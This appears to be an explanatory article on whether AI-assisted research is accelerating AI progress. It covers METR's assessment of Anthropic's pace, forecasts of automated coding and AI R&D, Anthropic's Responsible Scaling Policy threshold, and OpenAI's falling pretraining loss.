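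The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity rose fourfold over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was only about 9% per point. If it rose by a factor of 1.55, as Redwood Research estimated, the gain was less than 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

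The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a much higher estimate, about ten times a year, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be enough. But the slower rate fits the index better. Computing for training has grown four to five times a year, so a tripling of software efficiency implies a rise of about 17 points a year, and a tenfold gain implies about 25. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the current rise at about 15 points.

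Acceleration could also be brief. If a model uses equal amounts of computing for two processes and agents can improve only one, the model can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved process ends up needing no computing at all. Similarly, instant coding can only double the speed of a researcher who spends half the day on it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. Improvements may also be concentrated in work that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, while other abilities advance more slowly.

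### What the forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project forecasts when companies will have an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI automates coding first, then research judgement, and then improves itself without human researchers. Further gains in coding matter less and less because there isn't enough computing power to run more experiments. In the fastest scenarios, progress accelerates mainly because AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments. This acceleration happens only if AI's judgement improves quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

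The group's latest update adds a forecast based on how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, assumes that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast today, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. This difference must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

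The forecast depends less on the current speed-up than on how fast it grows. If AI currently made programmers only 1.2 times as fast, the date would be about a year later. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, the wait would be 42 months. The evidence for the growth rate is weak. It relies heavily on two Anthropic surveys, taken seven months apart, which put the speed-up at 1.25 times and then 4 times. The earlier survey covered only 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The survey figures imply a doubling time of about two months, which Kokotajlo lengthened to account for an unusually strong model and other researchers' views.

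These assumptions also give a rough check on the 15% threshold. If the speed-up is 2, the doubling time is five months and the index rises 15 points a year, coding speed is rising by about 6% per point, and the speed of research as a whole is presumably rising by less.

All three of the AI Futures Project's forecasting methods, including one based on company revenue and one based on METR's time horizon, give similar dates for an automated coder. The forecasters find this somewhat encouraging, but they chose the inputs for every method and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

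METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, has eight parameters instead of 33. It uses Amdahl's law for labour, so AI that does 99% of the tasks makes researchers 100 times as productive. In the model, AI never does 100% of the tasks, and research judgement isn't modelled separately. Labour has 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and computing, which is less than in Greenblatt's rule. The model can still predict rapid progress because it assumes computing grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses.

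Epoch AI's GATE model includes the wider economy, where success with AI pays for more computing. It starts from an estimate of how much computing it would take to train an AI that can do everything people do.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, one author | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| METR's simplified model | AI does 99% of AI R&D | Median of 2032 |
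| Epoch AI's GATE, with median inputs | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2034 |

These dates are for different milestones, so comparing them can't show which model is the most optimistic. An automated coder might still need people to choose experiments, while AGI could also do most other jobs. Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is a judgement rather than the output of a model. It puts the chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%, up from about 15% before.

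Sceptics have long doubted that automation would lead to an intelligence explosion. In the 2025 podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu predicted that AGI would arrive in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible, though they expected AI to make the economy grow extremely fast. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, expected AI to become reliable at many tasks that it rarely completed at the time, but thought software development would still face largely the same constraints. The rapid improvement in coding agents since then is therefore weak evidence against Lambert's position, which is mainly about what happens once coding becomes easy.

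Dean Ball is less certain in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. He writes that automated research might dramatically speed up familiar kinds of progress without most people noticing, because AI already improves faster than they can follow, or it might produce something fundamentally new. Ball says that people who expect less from automation point to diminishing returns. The main reason to expect more is that large efficiency gains still seem possible, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that individual companies achieve roughly fourfold gains each year.

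METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, how likely the pace of AI progress was to triple before 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform people at month-long, open-ended research projects, but neither group thought that AI beating people at day-long benchmark tasks would be very informative. The survey dates from August 2025, before the release of the agents that many programmers credit with changing their work, so the answers could be quite different today.

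## Is AI progress speeding up, and are agents the cause?

Anthropic's models have probably improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, at least on clearly defined tasks. The company's use of AI in its own research is probably the main reason now, though it doesn't seem to have started the acceleration. The public can't check most of the evidence. At OpenAI, progress on one important measure has sped up even more, but the company attributes most of this to long-term research and computing power.

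### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, which published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records, including unreleased models' benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on agents and the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

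METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Drawing also on the interviews and the other records, METR concludes that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it also covers doubts about the index itself, such as whether a higher score means a more useful model. The METR staff on the project disagreed among themselves, but most hold this view.

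METR hadn't expected to find this. A clear acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast, because returns diminish and past progress depended heavily on growth in computing power. According to the newsletter thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When sceptical evaluators change their minds after seeing a company's private data, that is some evidence that the data are persuasive.

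### Faster than what?

METR measures acceleration by dividing the recent rate of growth by an earlier one, so the result depends on which earlier period it chooses. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 in October 2023, and its best models in the next three Octobers score 110, 130 and 158.5. The yearly gains are 10, 20 and 28.5 points.

| Earlier period | Earlier growth per year | Latest growth per year | Acceleration |
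|---|---|---|---|
| Both earlier years | 15 points | 28.5 points | 1.9 times |
| First year only | 10 points | 28.5 points | 2.9 times |
| Second year only | 20 points | 28.5 points | 1.4 times |

All three answers are correct and come from the same four scores. In this example, progress sped up even more in the second year than in the third, so it would be wrong to look for a cause that first appeared in the third year.

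METR's real estimate is about as sensitive. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make comparing them misleading. If Anthropic spent part of the past year catching up with its competitors, 1.4 is the better guide to the overall pace of AI progress.

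AI progress had also sped up earlier. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. Three of the four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the faster trend on its index to early 2024, about when METR's comparison period begins. For the industry as a whole, METR is therefore comparing the past year with a period when progress was already fast.

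The measured acceleration also depends on which models are counted. AI companies finish models months before they release them, and sometimes never release them. If the company in the example kept its 158.5-point model secret and its best public model scored 153, outsiders would see a gain of 23 points and an acceleration of only 1.5 times.

This is roughly what happened with Anthropic. It had already published estimates of its own acceleration in system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models. The estimate was at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 card and 1.7 times in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR calls these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according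 to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The unreleased models also help distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. With only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped when it introduced its Mythos models and otherwise rose at the old rate. Such a jump might come from building one much larger model and wouldn't continue. Todd raised a similar doubt in the spring in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warning that an impressive result on agentic tasks was a single data point and might reflect an unsustainable increase in training compute.

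Given the later models' scores, a jump alone is an unlikely explanation, but it may still be part of one. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart by model family. The scores fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This informal reanalysis covers only a few points, but it shows that METR's data are compatible with a lasting acceleration well below 1.9 times.

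| Estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| dprkay, after a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 times |

Every estimate in the table is above 1, so Anthropic's progress on this index has very probably sped up, though by how much is less certain. Calling it "two years of progress in one" also means assuming that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down, which nobody has an independent way to check.

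### How much of it is due to AI?

METR, which had Anthropic's own figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A rough calculation suggests that such a change would have been hard to miss. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that making software 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points to a model's score. If extra training compute raises scores as much as an equal gain in efficiency, the additional 14 points a year would require compute's yearly growth factor to be eight to nine times what it was before. Training compute in the industry had been growing by a factor of four or five a year, so Anthropic's would have had to grow by a factor of around 40.

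Anthropic's public statements are also hard to reconcile with growth on that scale. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 calculations in training, and many used far less. He gave this figure because people often overestimate how much computing power the company's models need (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

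METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72).

This effect is large compared with earlier estimates of how much agents help researchers. AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 2.7 times as productive to produce it, according to Greenblatt's rule of thumb for combining labour and computing, while the more credible estimates from spring 2026 were around 1.6. Part of the gap could be a real increase in productivity, since the researchers had better models by October. But the rule may also be wrong, or AI's share may be lower than 80%.

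The start of the acceleration is especially hard to attribute to agents. METR dates it to October 2025, but many programmers say agents only became useful with the November 2025 models, and turning better research into a finished model takes months. METR therefore thinks that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time.

Reasoning models drove the earlier acceleration, and OpenAI developed the first of them before coding agents were much use. A similar discovery, or much better training data, could have sped up Anthropic's progress without much help from AI. METR had information on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods and on its use of data, which should help identify such discoveries. But this information can't fully separate the effect of a discovery from the effect of agents, because a person may have had the idea while agents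 ran the experiments that made it work.

Hiring is a weaker explanation. Growing the number of researchers by the same percentage every year helps maintain the pace of progress as research gets harder, but it doesn't explain why progress would speed up. For that, the growth rate would have to rise, or the new researchers would have to be unusually good. METR could look for both because it had data on staff numbers and on who had contributed to which advances.

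METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to normal would look like acceleration, and less of the apparent speedup would be due to AI. This objection seems more serious than the one about hiring, because it would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

AECI may also exaggerate the acceleration because it consists largely of tasks that are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so a company that does more of it can raise its models' scores faster than their usefulness. Naam argues that benchmarks in general have this bias. He points to the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's earlier trend would predict. This evidence comes from a different company and covers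 only four months, but it is a good reason not to assume that progress on messy work has doubled too. However, METR found signs that AECI has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world impact.

### Assistants, not replacements

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less by making its own contributions. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without people. This agrees with Anthropic's automation index, in which no area of research had reached the level where AI works alone.

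Suppose a researcher has an idea for a better training method. One agent writes the code in an hour instead of two days, another runs the trials overnight, and the researcher sees the results the next morning. The agents have saved several days, but they would have contributed nothing without the researcher's idea. This kind of help can speed up progress a good deal while people still decide what to try.

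METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, and no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, whether in research methods, training compute, experiment compute, or data. It therefore considers further acceleration a significant risk. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in this part of its assessment. The forecast seems to deserve less weight than the finding that progress has already sped up.

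### What the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

The missing evidence might not settle the matter. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. It matters that other experts can't see the data, because they might reach a different conclusion.

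McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends them by saying that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The second reason has some merit, because METR's main worry is that AI progress will become too fast to control. But it also means that Anthropic can safely publish less of the evidence when that evidence is more convincing.

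McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much. Many of his colleagues are less cautious. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

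METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. The answers also look too high compared with the other evidence. Under Greenblatt's rule, making researchers 12 times as productive would make research almost four times as fast, which is above METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

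Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing its models' risks, includes an early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not on the assessment team, wrote that, based on her reading of the report and the policy, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have already been crossed.

Anthropic had taken a different view in August. Its public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

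METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the threshold.

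Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of 2 depends on whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only AI's contribution. METR's estimate of about twice the earlier pace includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one. At that share, the overall pace would have to be 2.25 times the earlier one for AI's contribution alone to reach 2. That is within METR's range, so Cotra could well be right under either definition, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

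Anthropic's AI could cross the threshold and still be unable to do research without people. A threshold for acceleration is useful because it can give an earlier warning than a test of full automation would, a point METR had made in May when it criticized Anthropic's earlier risk report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low.

McCandlish promised a further report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against the policy. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The charts include three internal models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic was therefore still making substantial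 progress after METR's assessment ended, though one more model isn't enough to tell whether the pace was still rising.

### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's most striking evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was not in their training data.

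GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had 0.91. The model that began to produce OpenAI's major mathematical results in 2026 had about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%. This improvement matters more than it may seem to, because a model makes such a prediction for every token it writes.

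In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Progress in the earlier period was unusually slow on this measure, and a ratio gets very large when the earlier rate is close to zero, so AI progress at OpenAI has not become seven times as fast. Most of the improvement before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

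Nor did OpenAI's models stop improving during those years. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining and produced most of the gains from reasoning. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their AECI scores, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
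| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Loss is therefore good evidence of progress in pretraining but not of the finished model's capability.

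Loss can also understate progress. Some of the text is impossible to predict, so no model could reach a loss of zero, and nobody knows what the minimum is. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.75 removes half of the avoidable loss, compared with only a sixth if the minimum were zero. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as its models approach the minimum.

The measurements may be somewhat unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the company changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, the years of little progress would look flatter than they were. Neither problem seems likely to explain the whole drop in 2026. Microsoft measured its own MAI-2 Base model on the same sample and got 0.819,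 close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI isn't the only company well below the old level.

OpenAI's own capability index rises by 16.4 points a year, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's, which rises by 14. Two indexes could easily differ by that much because they use different tests, so this is much weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's comparison of Anthropic's models at different dates.

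OpenAI is more cautious about the cause than METR was in Anthropic's case. It attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more specific explanation that needs no help from agents. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems with pretraining, applied the improvements its researchers had accumulated, and used computing power it already had to train larger models in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened but thinks METR should have included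 it as the default explanation.

This explanation fits the timing well, since Spud appeared almost exactly where Cotra and Denain's second line begins. It also fits with OpenAI's pretraining researchers crediting people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra. For now, it seems to explain most of the fall in loss better than automation does.

The two explanations predict different things for 2027. If gw is right, the loss should soon start to fall more slowly, because a backlog of improvements can only be used once. If AI is taking over the design of training methods, the loss should keep falling fast, or even faster. OpenAI thinks AI could produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics. However, it notes that pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does.
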